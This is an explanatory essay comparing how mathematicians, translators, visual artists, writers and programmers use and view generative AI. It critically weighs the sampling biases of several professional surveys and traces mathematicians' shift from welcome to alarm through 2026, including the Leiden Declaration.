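# How mathematicians, translators, artists and programmers respond to the automation of their work by AI

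## The four professions and what AI now does in each

Mathematicians, translators, artists and programmers spend years learning to do things that computers now do too. Generative AI systems, trained on large collections of human work, produce text, images, program code or proofs on request. They translate contracts, draw book covers and write software. In November 2026, a mathematician working with one of these systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

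Many illustrators refuse to use AI tools, translators tend to use them with mixed feelings, and programmers have largely taken them into their daily work. Mathematicians stand out because their mood changed so fast. In July 2026, many of those at their world congress in Philadelphia still expected AI to help them rather than replace them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes how, less than two months later, some 150 students and faculty at Berkeley reacted with anger when a mathematician from an AI start-up told them that their profession might not survive. Since the four professions face such similar tools, their different reactions must come partly from the jobs themselves, which differ in who pays, on what terms, and which part of the work AI does.

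All four professions do expert cultural work, meaning skilled work that practitioners judge by standards they maintain themselves. Examples include proofs, translations, pictures, texts and programs. Mathematicians referee each other's papers, and programmers review each other's code. A client who reads no French relies on another French speaker to judge a French translation.

Economists call a tool a substitute when it does a person's work in their place, and a complement when it makes the person's own work more valuable. The same tool can substitute for one person and complement another. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate). One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between 2,000 dollars' worth of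 AI use for a professor and a postdoc at 40,000 dollars a year. The AI would complement the professor and substitute for the postdoc.

### The work, the paymaster and the machine

A research mathematician looks for questions worth asking, builds theories around them and proves theorems, and usually teaches as well. Hardly anyone buys theorems, and very few mathematicians work freelance. Universities pay them a salary from tuition, public budgets and research grants, and the most prized post is a tenured one, which the university cannot easily end. Golbeck, Barr and Rose's *Fall 2018 Departmental Profile Report* counted 13,371 tenured faculty in US mathematics and statistics departments, 3,813 on the tenure track and 8,691 in full-time posts that don't lead to tenure. Outside academic posts, *Mathematicians and Statisticians*, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations, lists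 34,600 jobs in 2024, chiefly in federal agencies and research companies.

Until recently AI mostly helped mathematicians with minor tasks. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, is one of more than 20 mathematicians in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. When he needed a technique from an unfamiliar field, he used to face a 500-page textbook with no assurance that the technique would apply to his problem. Now AI points him to the passages he needs. He also has it fill gaps in his proofs, following an approach he has already set out. The Riemann proof is a different kind of contribution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, steered the company's model Claude towards it, and by his own account Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The result is 17 million lines written for Lean, a proof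 assistant that checks every step of a proof in its formal language. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that the Lean community certified it within a day and that no human has read it through. So AI now does the part of the job that earns mathematicians their highest honours, but it has not yet given them an understanding of why this theorem is true, which many of them would consider the larger part of the job.

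Translators turn written text from one language into another, while interpreters do the same for speech. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* puts the two occupations' combined total in the US at about 73,900 jobs in 2025, with 28 percent self-employed. The freelance share is probably higher for translators alone, since hospitals, schools and courts keep interpreters on staff. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of the province's professional association. Of those who described their employment, 53 percent worked independently, 36.6 percent worked for a translation agency, and 8.7 percent had an in-house job at a company such as a bank or an insurer. Businesses and public bodies that need a document in another language pay for the work, often through an agency that takes the order and passes the text on.

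Translators have used software for decades, beginning with databases that retrieve sentences they translated before. Neural machine translation, which arrived in 2016, and generative AI, from 2022, produce the whole draft. Clients now often order post-editing, in which the translator corrects the machine's draft instead of starting from the original, usually at a lower rate. More of the Quebec translators agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted this way, and many had met clients who insisted on AI. These translators work mostly from English into French, which the systems handle relatively well, so a translator of Icelandic may see less of this change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still holds that in most cases computers cannot match a human translator, but it gives no measurement in support. Clients can also use a draft that falls short of that standard if correcting it costs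 less than commissioning a new translation.

Artists are harder to describe as one trade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* covers painters, sculptors, illustrators, potters and others, who held 53,400 jobs in 2025. Of these workers, 58 percent were self-employed. Many hold a second job. A painter typically makes the work first and then sells it, directly or through a gallery or dealer that takes an agreed share of the proceeds. An illustrator more often works to order, for a publisher or a maker of textiles, calendars or greeting cards. Other artists are salaried employees in advertising, games and corporate design departments, and answer to a manager.

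An image generator makes a finished picture from a one-sentence description, and Adobe Photoshop now includes AI functions that extend a picture or fill in part of it. Artists who use none of these tools still have to deal with AI-generated images. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals, 45 percent of whom encountered such images in their practice every day. Clients sometimes sent them, and one 3D artist who does not use image generators described receiving them as the starting point for a commission. That artist's position is close to that of a post-editing translator, who also works from a first version made by a machine.

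Writers, like artists, are paid in different ways. Novelists earn advances and royalties, which may not be enough to live on, journalists and technical writers earn salaries, and copywriters are paid a salary or by the piece. A chatbot will produce any of these kinds of text on request, and the most exposed writers are probably those whose readers never ask who wrote the text, such as people who write product descriptions. Members of one profession can also use AI in ways that displace another. One designer and illustrator in the survey by Jiang and colleagues uses ChatGPT to find marketing keywords for Amazon, a small job that might once have gone to a copywriter.

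Programmers are by far the largest group and the best paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives 1.7 million US jobs for software developers in 2025, at a median wage of $135,980, more than twice the translators' $60,170. Most developers work full time for an employer. Firms that design computer systems for others employ 29 percent of them, and the next largest employers are banks and insurers, software publishers and manufacturers. Developers work out what users need, design a system to meet those needs, and keep it running for years. Writing the code is only one stage of this work, and the Bureau says it is not a developer's primary responsibility.

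Writing code is the stage of programming that AI has taken furthest. A coding agent is an AI system that writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and corrects the faults, over many steps and with little human direction. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, so it is also program code, 17 million lines long. A young researcher whose work is largely coding told Brandenberger and colleagues that AI had made writing code dozens or hundreds of times more efficient, but that it tends to over-engineer and produces more code than one person can review. When AI writes the code, programmers spend more of their day specifying and checking, much as translators now do.

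### Divisions inside each profession

Each of the four professions includes people with different interests. Among translators, a localizer adapts a product's text and graphics so that the product seems to come from the country where it is sold, and usually works in a team. A literary translator translates novels or books of poems, where possible in conversation with the author. A corrected machine draft serves readers of a washing-machine manual well enough, because they only want to know which button to press. But people who read a translated poem are reading the translator's own choice of words, and a publisher who buys a machine translation gives up a good part of that.

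AI's effect on artists depends on whether they sell through galleries or work on commission. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects private collectors and museums to keep supporting fine artists, but expects AI-generated pictures to reduce employment among illustrators. It counts both in one category, so its forecast of a 3 percent decline over ten years averages two groups with different prospects. Collectors value a painting partly because a particular person painted it, while a greeting card maker has much less reason to care who made the picture.

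Mathematicians' responses to AI divide by job security. One junior researcher wrote to Brandenberger and colleagues that several professors had handed over AI-generated proofs to check. The professors presumably saw this as a convenient division of labour, but the junior researcher felt insulted at being demoted from collaborator to "machine checker". A tenured professor can treat AI as an assistant without risking their salary, while a doctoral student still has to persuade a hiring committee that the student's own theorems are worth something.

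The relation between senior and junior programmers is similar, though this argument is based on how their work is organised rather than on survey evidence. Senior engineers plan a project and direct others, while juniors have traditionally learned the trade by doing small, well-specified tasks. A coding agent also takes on such tasks, so it helps senior engineers but competes with juniors for the work that used to prepare them for senior roles.

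### Using AI, liking it and wanting it restricted

A profession's "attitude" to AI can mean whether its members use AI, whether they like using it, or whether they want its use restricted. These can differ even within one person. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues would "strongly prefer to never use AI in math", but uses it for fear of falling behind, and would strictly obey a field-wide agreement on how much use is acceptable.

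This is consistent. Suppose two postdocs compete for one position, and both would rather work without AI. If neither uses it, they compete on equal terms. If only one does, that one publishes more and probably gets the job. Each therefore has a reason to use AI whatever the other does. If both use it, they compete on equal terms again but work in a way they dislike. Both would be better off under a rule that stopped them both from using AI, but neither can bring that about by abstaining alone. The argument assumes that AI gives its users an advantage and that someone can tell who is using it. The second assumption is doubtful, since another respondent, who avoids AI altogether, suspects colleagues of understating their use when they disclose it.

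Employees can arrive at the same combination without any rivalry, when a manager tells them to use the tool. An animator and illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that their employer encourages AI so strongly that it "feels mandatory". Counting that person as an adopter would be correct but wouldn't show what they think of AI.

A single scale from dislike to like can also hide mixed feelings. Bowker and Rodrigues offered the translators they surveyed "neutral" and "mixed feelings" as separate answers, since having no strong view differs from being pulled both ways. Only 4 percent chose neutral, while 44 percent chose mixed feelings. A questionnaire with a single midpoint would have combined the two groups and made the profession look indifferent. People who want to restrict AI may also want different restrictions. One young mathematician's complaint is about training rather than use. This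 person wants papers to stay free for everyone to read, but wants to stop AI companies from building systems out of them.

Two professions can compare differently depending on whether we measure their use of AI or their opinion of it. Jiang and colleagues found that 85 percent of the visual artists they surveyed never use generative AI in their work. Most of the young mathematicians, surveyed separately, use it at least a little. Yet 99 percent of the artists dislike generative AI, and more than half of the mathematicians who use it for research dislike it too, at least in their own research. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and people with strong feelings are more likely to volunteer, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the mathematicians' heavier use is still poor evidence that they are content.

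## What artists, writers, translators and programmers say and do about AI

Most of the evidence on how these professions see AI comes from questionnaires that people chose to fill in. How much this self-selection exaggerates strong views depends on how the researchers found their respondents. An invitation sent to every member of an association at least reaches the indifferent ones, while a link passed between friends may never reach people who disagree with whoever sent it first. Surveying more people from the same circle gives a more precise estimate for that circle but doesn't remove the bias.

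### Artists

Jiang and colleagues recruited 378 professional artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 92 percent strongly disliked generative AI, and 80 percent believed that they compete with it. Only 17 percent felt positive about the future of their careers, including an illustrator and printer who had gained customers who wanted handmade work. Thirty-five respondents came through flyers at a professional convention or through artists whom the researchers trusted. The other 343 answered a call on social media, which the lead researcher, also a professional illustrator, had asked artists in a personal network to spread on sites such as Bluesky, Discord and Instagram. Those who responded had to show that they were professionals, for example with a portfolio. This kept out impostors but didn't ensure that the sample's opinions were typical.

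Some of these artists tried image generators early and gave them up. One experimented with Midjourney while it was still in testing, but stopped after learning that its makers had used artists' work without permission. Another tried several tools and never got a usable picture. Others try to keep AI out of their work. A graphic designer has stopped updating Photoshop and keeps switching off new features, and an illustrator dropped Adobe's programs, fearing that the company would train AI on clients' work. Another artist records the process of making most pieces, in case someone claims that a machine made them. These habits take time and sometimes mean giving up a familiar tool, so the artists' dislike of AI is probably sincere.

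A large majority of illustrators may well dislike generative AI, but the survey can't establish whether that majority is 80 percent or 99 percent. If only 70 percent of professional artists disliked it, there would be 2.3 who did for every one who didn't, while the sample has 99 for every one. To produce that sample, people who dislike AI would have to be about 42 times as likely to take part as everyone else. If the true share is 90 percent, they need only be 11 times as likely. A factor of 42 would be hard to believe if the survey had been mailed to every artist in the country. It is more plausible here because the call for participants spread outward from one illustrator's acquaintances, and artists who use AI may have few friends in those circles. Jiang and colleagues also warn that they presented the study as one about effects on the workplace, which may have attracted people with complaints.

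An earlier and broader sample gave much milder answers. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed the responses of the 252 practising artists in the US from a survey that Lovato and colleagues published in 2024. Sixty of them saw AI art only as a threat to art workers and 44 saw it only as a positive development, together 41 percent of the sample. Another 55 saw it as both. The rest were neutral on at least one of the two questions or rejected both descriptions. At least 99 artists, or 39 percent, therefore thought AI art was a positive development in some way.

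Part of the gap probably comes from who these artists are. The sample included 108 painters and 49 photographers but only six illustrators, while Jiang and colleagues quote many illustrators, who sell the kind of picture a client can most easily get from AI. The questions also differ. An artist who dislikes image generators may still agree that they are useful, and would then count as hostile in one survey and as having mixed views in the other. In one common combination of views, shared by 18 of the 252, artists saw AI as both a threat and a useful tool, wanted its use disclosed, and believed that artists own what it makes from their work, yet were willing to donate their own work as training data for free. These people would be hard to place on a scale from dislike to like.

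Of the artists who had used AI art models, 30 percent saw both threat and benefit, compared with 11 percent of those who hadn't. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein suggest that experience makes people's views more complex. It is equally possible that artists who already saw some good in the tools were the ones who tried them. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers who follow the same people over several years can at least see which of them change their minds.

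For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. Each year the painters rated from 0 to 10 how positive they felt about applying generative AI to creative work. The average fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, when AI images were flooding the sites where the painters showed their own work, and several called the AI images garbage or soulless. It then rose to 5.1 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024, and slipped to 7.6 in 2025. Their fear that AI would make everyone's pictures look alike dropped from 7.4 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2024. But over the same years they became more concerned about copyright and authorship, and by 2024 nearly everyone rated the need to clarify them at 9 or 10.

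The study is tiny, but its recruitment has one advantage over that of Jiang and colleagues. The painters signed up in 2021, when almost none of them had used generative AI in their work, so they can't have joined to vent anger at the tools that came later. The few who dropped out may have been the unhappiest, but even if they had all scored 0 in 2025, the group's average would still have been about 6. The painters' change of heart was not entirely free, since many described taking up AI reluctantly because their peers had.

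Professionals ended up warmer toward AI than hobbyists, at close to 8 against about 6, and worried less about falling demand. If fear for income were the main reason for disliking AI, hobbyists should have been warmer, since they have no income to lose. Professionals may like AI more because a faster tool helps them meet deadlines, while people who paint for pleasure have less reason to want to finish sooner. However, the comparison covers only five professionals and three hobbyists, so one or two different people could have reversed it. It also leaves out painters who stopped working professionally, because Meng and colleagues compared only those whose professional status stayed the same for all five years.

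### Writers and designers

The results of surveys of writers depend heavily on which writers are asked. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova, 2025) surveyed 301 freelancers in 49 countries around the beginning of 2025. Of these, 73 percent used chatbots, and most of those users did so often or almost always. The users valued the speed but complained of unnatural language, factual errors and invented references. More than 60 percent of all respondents named the loss of a personal voice among the main limitations.

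All of them worked through Toloka, a platform where writers produce texts for training AI systems, and one of the researchers works for the company. People who object to AI on principle are unlikely to write its training material for a living, so the sample is probably skewed towards writers who accept AI, the opposite of the skew in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. The researchers paid respondents their usual hourly rate, which gave people without strong views a reason to answer, and about 40 percent of those invited completed the questionnaire, a high share for a survey of this kind. The sample may therefore represent Toloka's writers fairly well but still be a poor guide to the views of copywriters who have lost clients to ChatGPT.

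Forty-three percent of the writers saw AI as a potential threat to jobs but thought human expertise would remain essential, 23 percent saw a minor threat, and 18 percent a significant one. Writers who used chatbots felt just as threatened as those who didn't, although the users viewed AI's progress in general more positively. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that these writers, whose income depends on the AI industry, adopt AI despite feeling threatened. The comparison between users and non-users is more reliable than the 73 percent figure because both groups were recruited in the same way.

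They also watched 36 of the writers use a chatbot to write an advertisement for a local event, usually in a language other than English, and then edit it. In 58 percent of cases the writers changed the chatbot's draft only slightly, and in a quarter they rewrote most of it. Some of the slight changes were important, so a client who judged these writers by the number of words they changed would underestimate their contribution. One writer corrected a mistake about what people in the region eat during Ramadan, and a Ukrainian writer replaced a phrase that made no sense.

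Fiction writers seem to be less accepting. Ivanova and colleagues contrast their respondents with those of Lamb, Brown and Grossman, who found in 2024 that queer and disabled fiction writers were markedly more opposed to AI than their peers and treated its use as an ethical problem. This may also affect Jiang and colleagues' survey of visual artists, in which about two thirds of those who answered the question identified as LGBTQ+. If queer artists are more opposed to AI than other artists, as queer fiction writers appear to be, the sample will be more hostile to AI than the profession as a whole.

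In Britain, the University of Exeter's DIGIT Lab surveyed 500 creative professionals in fields from photography to advertising. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that 81 percent of designers held that belief, compared with 63 percent of writers and journalists, and that 70 percent of all respondents worried about job losses. Seventy-eight percent agreed that AI-generated work often feels homogenised and is less likely to connect with audiences than human work. That question combines two negative claims, so someone who agreed with only one of them could not answer accurately. Respondents who agreed with both might still use AI every day for invoices and first drafts.

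The same survey's usage figures also need care. DIGIT Lab found that 94 percent of respondents used AI somewhere in their process, but only 52 percent of designers did. With 500 respondents, that leaves 30 people who don't use AI. Even if all 30 were designers, the sample could include only about 62 designers, since 48 percent of them don't use it. Either the finding that designers are the most sceptical group rests on a few dozen people, or the two usage figures come from different questions, such as whether someone uses AI at all and whether they use it to design. In both cases, the 18-point gap between designers and writers is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

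### Translators

Translators were already using AI more than other authors, and losing more work to it, before most of these surveys began. In 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed 787 of its members. Of the translators, 37 percent had used AI to support their work, compared with 25 percent of non-fiction writers, according to WritersServices. A third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, compared with a quarter of illustrators. Both findings may have the same cause, since a program that drafts a contract's translation well enough to save the translator an hour may also draft it well enough for a client to do without the translator. The published figures don't show whether the translators who used AI were the same ones who lost work, but they suggest that a profession's heavy use of a tool is a poor indicator of how much its members benefit from it.

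Literary translators found AI much less useful at that stage. In October 2023, CEATL, the European council of literary translators' associations, surveyed 1,497 translators from 34 member associations (*AI Survey for individual literary translators*, 2024). Half had chosen to use AI tools on a literary translation, but most of these had done so only a few times, for single phrases or sentences. About 70 percent found the tools hardly useful or not useful at all, and only about one in ten had ever received a request for post-editing. The survey also had 235 respondents who belonged to no member association.

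The Quebec survey by Bowker and Rodrigues is more recent, and its recruitment was more even than in most surveys. In November 2025 the province's professional association invited all of its roughly 2,750 members. By the end of December, 499 people had started the questionnaire and 175 had finished it, or about 6 percent of those invited. The question about overall feelings came early, and 307 people answered it. Of these, 44 percent had mixed feelings about AI in the profession, a little over a quarter felt positive, and just over a fifth felt negative. These responses are mild, given that the translators commonly reported losing work to AI.

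Only 197 people were still answering when they reached a later question about whether they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Twenty-nine percent said yes, 18 percent were undecided and 53 percent said no. The drop-off could have pushed these figures either way. Translators close to leaving may not have bothered to finish a 45-minute form, while those with a lot to complain about may have been more likely to finish it. The survey also has almost no data on beginners. Four in five of those who reported their experience had more than ten years of it, and only four people had two years or less.

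Most respondents were trying to adapt. They commonly planned to specialise or take further training, and many had broadened their services or were explaining to clients what a human translator adds. But of the 48 who could supervise a student's work placement, 13 were no longer willing to because of AI and ten had become less willing, while seven had become more willing. Quebec's association requires a placement in the degrees that lead to certification, so students may find it harder to enter the profession if experienced translators lose confidence in it.

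Bowker and Rodrigues find their results somewhat starker than those from the UK, where Sakamoto and colleagues reported in 2025 that 66 percent of translators expected to stay in the profession for at least five more years. But the British question covered every reason for leaving, including retirement, while the Quebec question was only about AI. Nearly half of the Quebec respondents have worked for more than 20 years, and some of them will presumably retire within five years whatever happens to machine translation. If they had been asked the British question, even fewer might have said they planned to stay.

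The main source for Europe as a whole is the yearly European Language Industry Survey. Bowker and Rodrigues compare their findings with its 2026 edition, and note that translators in Europe also report a drop in the volume of work, while business in entertainment, arts and culture has picked up. The survey's analysts saw hints that the industry is becoming reluctant to take interns, but didn't think they had enough data yet to call it a trend. About half of the respondents are independent translators. The others are a mixed group, since the Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation's *Final week to contribute to the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026* (2025) also invited language companies, students and teachers to take part. An average for "the industry" can therefore combine answers from freelancers, who lose income when the rate for post-editing falls, and from the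 agencies that hire them, which may save money.

CEATL sent its own members a new questionnaire, open from 12 to 31 January 2026, and asked them to forward the invitation to colleagues. It said it wanted evidence to present to European policymakers on translators' behalf. Academics in Zagreb and Catalonia took on the analysis. They can check the calculations, but they can't control who forwards the link to whom. CEATL also takes a side in the invitation, calling the term "post-editing" inadequate for literature and saying that AI output lacks the creative and interpretative side of a literary translation. That may be true, but translators who think the machine's draft is decent read, before the first question, that it isn't a translation. Some will answer more cautiously as a result, and some may leave the survey.

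A survey invitation that defines AI broadly can also raise the figures for use. CEATL includes neural machine translation, such as DeepL and Google Translate, along with chatbots, as Bowker and Rodrigues did in Quebec. A translator who has run difficult sentences through DeepL since 2018 is an AI user by this definition, but might answer no to a survey that asked only about generative AI.

### Programmers

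The largest survey by far is of programmers. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's technical questions, has run it every year since 2011 and has asked about AI tools since 2023. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44 percent of developers used these tools in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. The 2025 survey had more than 49,000 respondents. News reports widely repeated its figure of 84 percent, which also counts developers who planned to use AI tools but had not started.

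Developers' trust in AI fell as their use of it rose. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that 46 percent of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025, up from 31 percent the year before. The share with a favourable view of the tools fell to 60 percent. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that AI integration ranked second to last among the things developers care about when deciding whether to endorse a new technology, and that a quality product mattered much more. Trust can fall as use rises because a programmer who uses a chatbot all day sees many more of its mistakes than one who uses it once a month.

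Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), published in October, has 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of those who gave their view of AI tools at work, 62 percent were favourable, 22 percent unfavourable and 15 percent neutral. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71 percent of people who use AI daily were favourable. The overall rise from 60 to 62 percent is too small to show that opinion improved, especially as only 14,428 people, fewer than half of those who took the survey, answered this question. It is safer to read it as a sign that the fall of 2025 didn't continue.

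Stack Overflow's figures for 2025 and 2026 can't show whether programmers have come to trust AI more, because the survey changed the answers on offer. Stack Overflow says 87 percent of respondents have some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". In 2025 developers rated how much they trusted the accuracy of the output. In 2026 they chose between statements about when they trust it, and the most common choice, at 48 percent, was that they trust it when they can easily verify the result. Someone who checks every line because the tool is often wrong could truthfully choose that statement, and could just as truthfully have reported distrust a year earlier. Another 16 percent trust AI for low-risk tasks only, 12 percent don't trust it for most of their work, and only 7 percent trust it for many tasks including important decisions. Programmers may well trust AI more than they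 did, since the tools have improved a great deal.

Even the figures for AI use aren't directly comparable from year to year, because Stack Overflow changed its survey questions. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83 percent of respondents used at least one AI tool in their work in 2026; the earlier figure was 79 percent. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) describes the changes. Until 2025, Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about their role at work and had people tick the kinds of tool they used, and a list tends to remind people of things they'd otherwise forget. It also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data now counts people who create code as a primary part of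 their job.

Programmers' uses of AI have changed more than the number who use it. In a smaller survey in spring 2026, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59 percent used AI agents at work, almost double the share a year earlier. In the main survey, 73 percent of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day, and about a third of daily AI users spend at least four hours a day using it. They mostly have AI write code in areas they know well (67 percent) and find faults (61 percent), while only 20 percent use it to release or repair systems that customers already depend on. Three quarters rate AI as useful for writing code, as Ardan Labs notes, but just 35 percent rate it as useful for communicating with other people, and 46 percent neither use it for that nor plan to. So programmers who view AI favourably often do so for particular tasks, which may not include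 writing to colleagues.

The 62 percent figure also does not mean that respondents are content with what has happened to the job. In 2026 only 22 percent described themselves as happy at work, down slightly from 24 percent in 2025, and 33 percent described themselves as unhappy. Nothing in the survey ties this to AI, and layoffs and a poor job market are obvious alternative explanations.

Self-selection probably works differently here than among the artists. Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. It also found that 64 percent of people now visit the site less for simple questions, because a chatbot answers them. The programmers who rely most on AI may therefore be the least likely to see the invitation, which would make the profession look less favourable towards AI than it is. A similar effect might explain the fall in responses from more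 than 49,000 to under 31,000 in a year. But programmers who are tired of hearing about AI may abandon a questionnaire with so many questions about it, which would skew the results the other way. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

### One interview for several professions

It would help to ask several professions the same questions at the same time. Anthropic came close in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), which used an interviewing program built on its own model, Claude, to ask 1,250 professionals how they use AI at work. The group included 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists, and 125 people in creative work such as writing or visual art. Of the creative professionals, 97 percent said that AI saved them time, whereas 85 percent of the visual artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues said that they never use it at work.

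Most of the difference must come from who took part. Anthropic recruited participants through platforms that pay people for small online tasks, though all the participants had another main occupation. They agreed to discuss their use of AI with an AI, which an illustrator who has uninstalled Photoshop to avoid AI would be unlikely to do. Anthropic also sells the technology and used AI to help analyse the transcripts, so it had an interest in a positive result and was involved in every stage of producing it. The 97 percent figure is best read as applying to creative workers who already use AI and don't mind talking to it.

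Seventy percent of the creative professionals in the company's study mentioned having to manage how their peers judged them for using AI. An artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues said that art directors in serious illustration immediately blacklist anyone caught with AI art. Artists in that position have a reason to hide their AI use, perhaps even from researchers. Jiang and colleagues sent each verified artist a personal link, and a cautious respondent might have wondered who would see the answers. For this reason alone, the true share of visual artists who never use AI may be somewhat below 85 percent, though nobody knows by how much.

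### Different questions, different years

Programmers probably view AI more favourably than translators do, but the different answer choices in their surveys could account for the whole difference in the results. In the Stack Overflow survey, 62 percent of programmers were favourable, while in Quebec little more than a quarter of translators were positive. However, 44 percent of the Quebec translators chose "mixed feelings", an answer that Stack Overflow didn't offer. Given Stack Overflow's list, they would have spread across the other answers. If all of them had chosen a favourable answer, which is very unlikely, about 70 percent of translators would have counted as favourable, more than the programmers.

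Differences in survey dates distort comparisons just as much. The Chinese painters' average rose from 1.2 to 8.1 in two years, so someone who surveyed illustrators in 2022 and programmers in 2024 might have attributed to temperament a difference caused by the passage of time. The freelance writers answered around the beginning of 2025, before coding agents were in common use, and the programmers' latest answers are from 2026, so the two groups had very different tools in mind.

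Comparisons within a single survey avoid much of this. The Society of Authors sent its translators and non-fiction writers the same questionnaire, so differences in wording or date can't explain the 12-point difference in their use of AI. Self-selection can still distort the comparison if it affects one group more than the other, for instance if translators who had lost work were especially keen to tell their union about it. That would inflate the share of translators reporting lost work, but it is harder to see why it would inflate the share who admit to using AI.

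## How mathematicians moved from welcome to alarm

Most of the surveys of artists, translators and programmers measured each group's opinion only once, when it reflected the tools of that year. Opinion in mathematics is easier to follow over time. AI went from minor problems to the Riemann hypothesis within eleven months of 2026, and several prominent mathematicians gave their views publicly more than once during that period.

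### Fifty years of computer proofs

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of cases, which the computer checked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts the long debate this started about whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof at all.

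Mathematicians gradually came to accept such proofs. In the 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, quoted by Understanding AI, Jordan Ellenberg joked that "once your laptop can do it, it's not mathematics anymore". Ellenberg expected that if machines took over more of what mathematicians call research, mathematicians would reclassify that work as "computation" and move on to something else. He made an exception for machines that surpass human mental powers altogether.

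In 2023, when chatbots were new, this history was used to argue that writers should learn from mathematicians, who had handed over their drudgery and moved on to harder work. New Scientist's *How to be OK with AI* made a similar case in March 2026. It argued that long practice with computer proofs had prepared mathematicians for AI, and presented them as a model for other fields, where AI was causing coding errors and layoffs.

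The argument assumes that the other profession earns its living as mathematicians do. Mathematicians are not paid by the calculation, so they lost no income when computers began to calculate for them, whereas a copywriter sells the text itself. The precedent is also weaker than it looks for mathematicians, because Appel and Haken came up with the idea themselves and used the computer only for speed. It shows how mathematicians respond to a machine that does the tedious part of a proof, but they had no experience of one that also finds the idea.

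### May to August 2026

At the start of 2026 AI was still solving problems that few mathematicians cared about. In January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several conjectures left by Paul Erdős, a mathematician known for posing many problems, but Liu notes that one of them had already appeared in a Chinese olympiad selection test in 2012. In an interview that *From Solvers to Research* (2026) dates to December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription.

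The unit distance result in May was a much bigger advance. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet. In a well-chosen grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the count stays below n to that power once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by using number theory to build arrangements whose count exceeds n to some fixed power above 1 for arbitrarily large n. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and Liu reports that many considered it worthy of a top journal.

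The first collective statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), followed on 2 June. Work on it began in September 2025, when about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists met in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. Sixteen of them then spent eight months drafting the text and consulting colleagues, according to *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* by Harris (2026), who was one of the sixteen.

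The drafters list five values they want to preserve. Proofs should give certainty and understanding, results should have named authors who answer for them, and anyone should in principle be able to check an argument. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards and choose for themselves what to study. The drafters see a threat to each value. AI produces plausible but wrong arguments, and it returns other people's ideas without citing them. Hiring and funding may favour problems that AI can handle. Companies announce results in press releases before anyone can evaluate them, and their growing role may steer research towards questions that suit their products.

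The declaration states that mathematicians have "a choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence", and asks those who use it to disclose it, take responsibility for errors and look for the human sources of a result. It calls on professional societies to prevent AI training on papers without the authors' consent, and on governments to regulate the AI industry and discount its publicity. Written "in solidarity with other research endeavors and creative professions facing similar challenges", it also encourages mathematicians to support those professions.

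Harris counted more than 2,100 signatures on the Leiden Declaration by 11 June, along with endorsements from the International Mathematical Union and from Peter Scholze and Terence Tao, two of the best-known living mathematicians. The list on the declaration's website later grew to 4,443. Critics often said the declaration neglected the benefits of AI. In Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*, Harris called this criticism "frankly annoying", since the press had advertised the benefits for years and most of the mathematicians it quoted expected AI to change their subject for the better. Harris is a critic of the industry, so this account of the press coverage is fairly good evidence that the public mood was still favourable.

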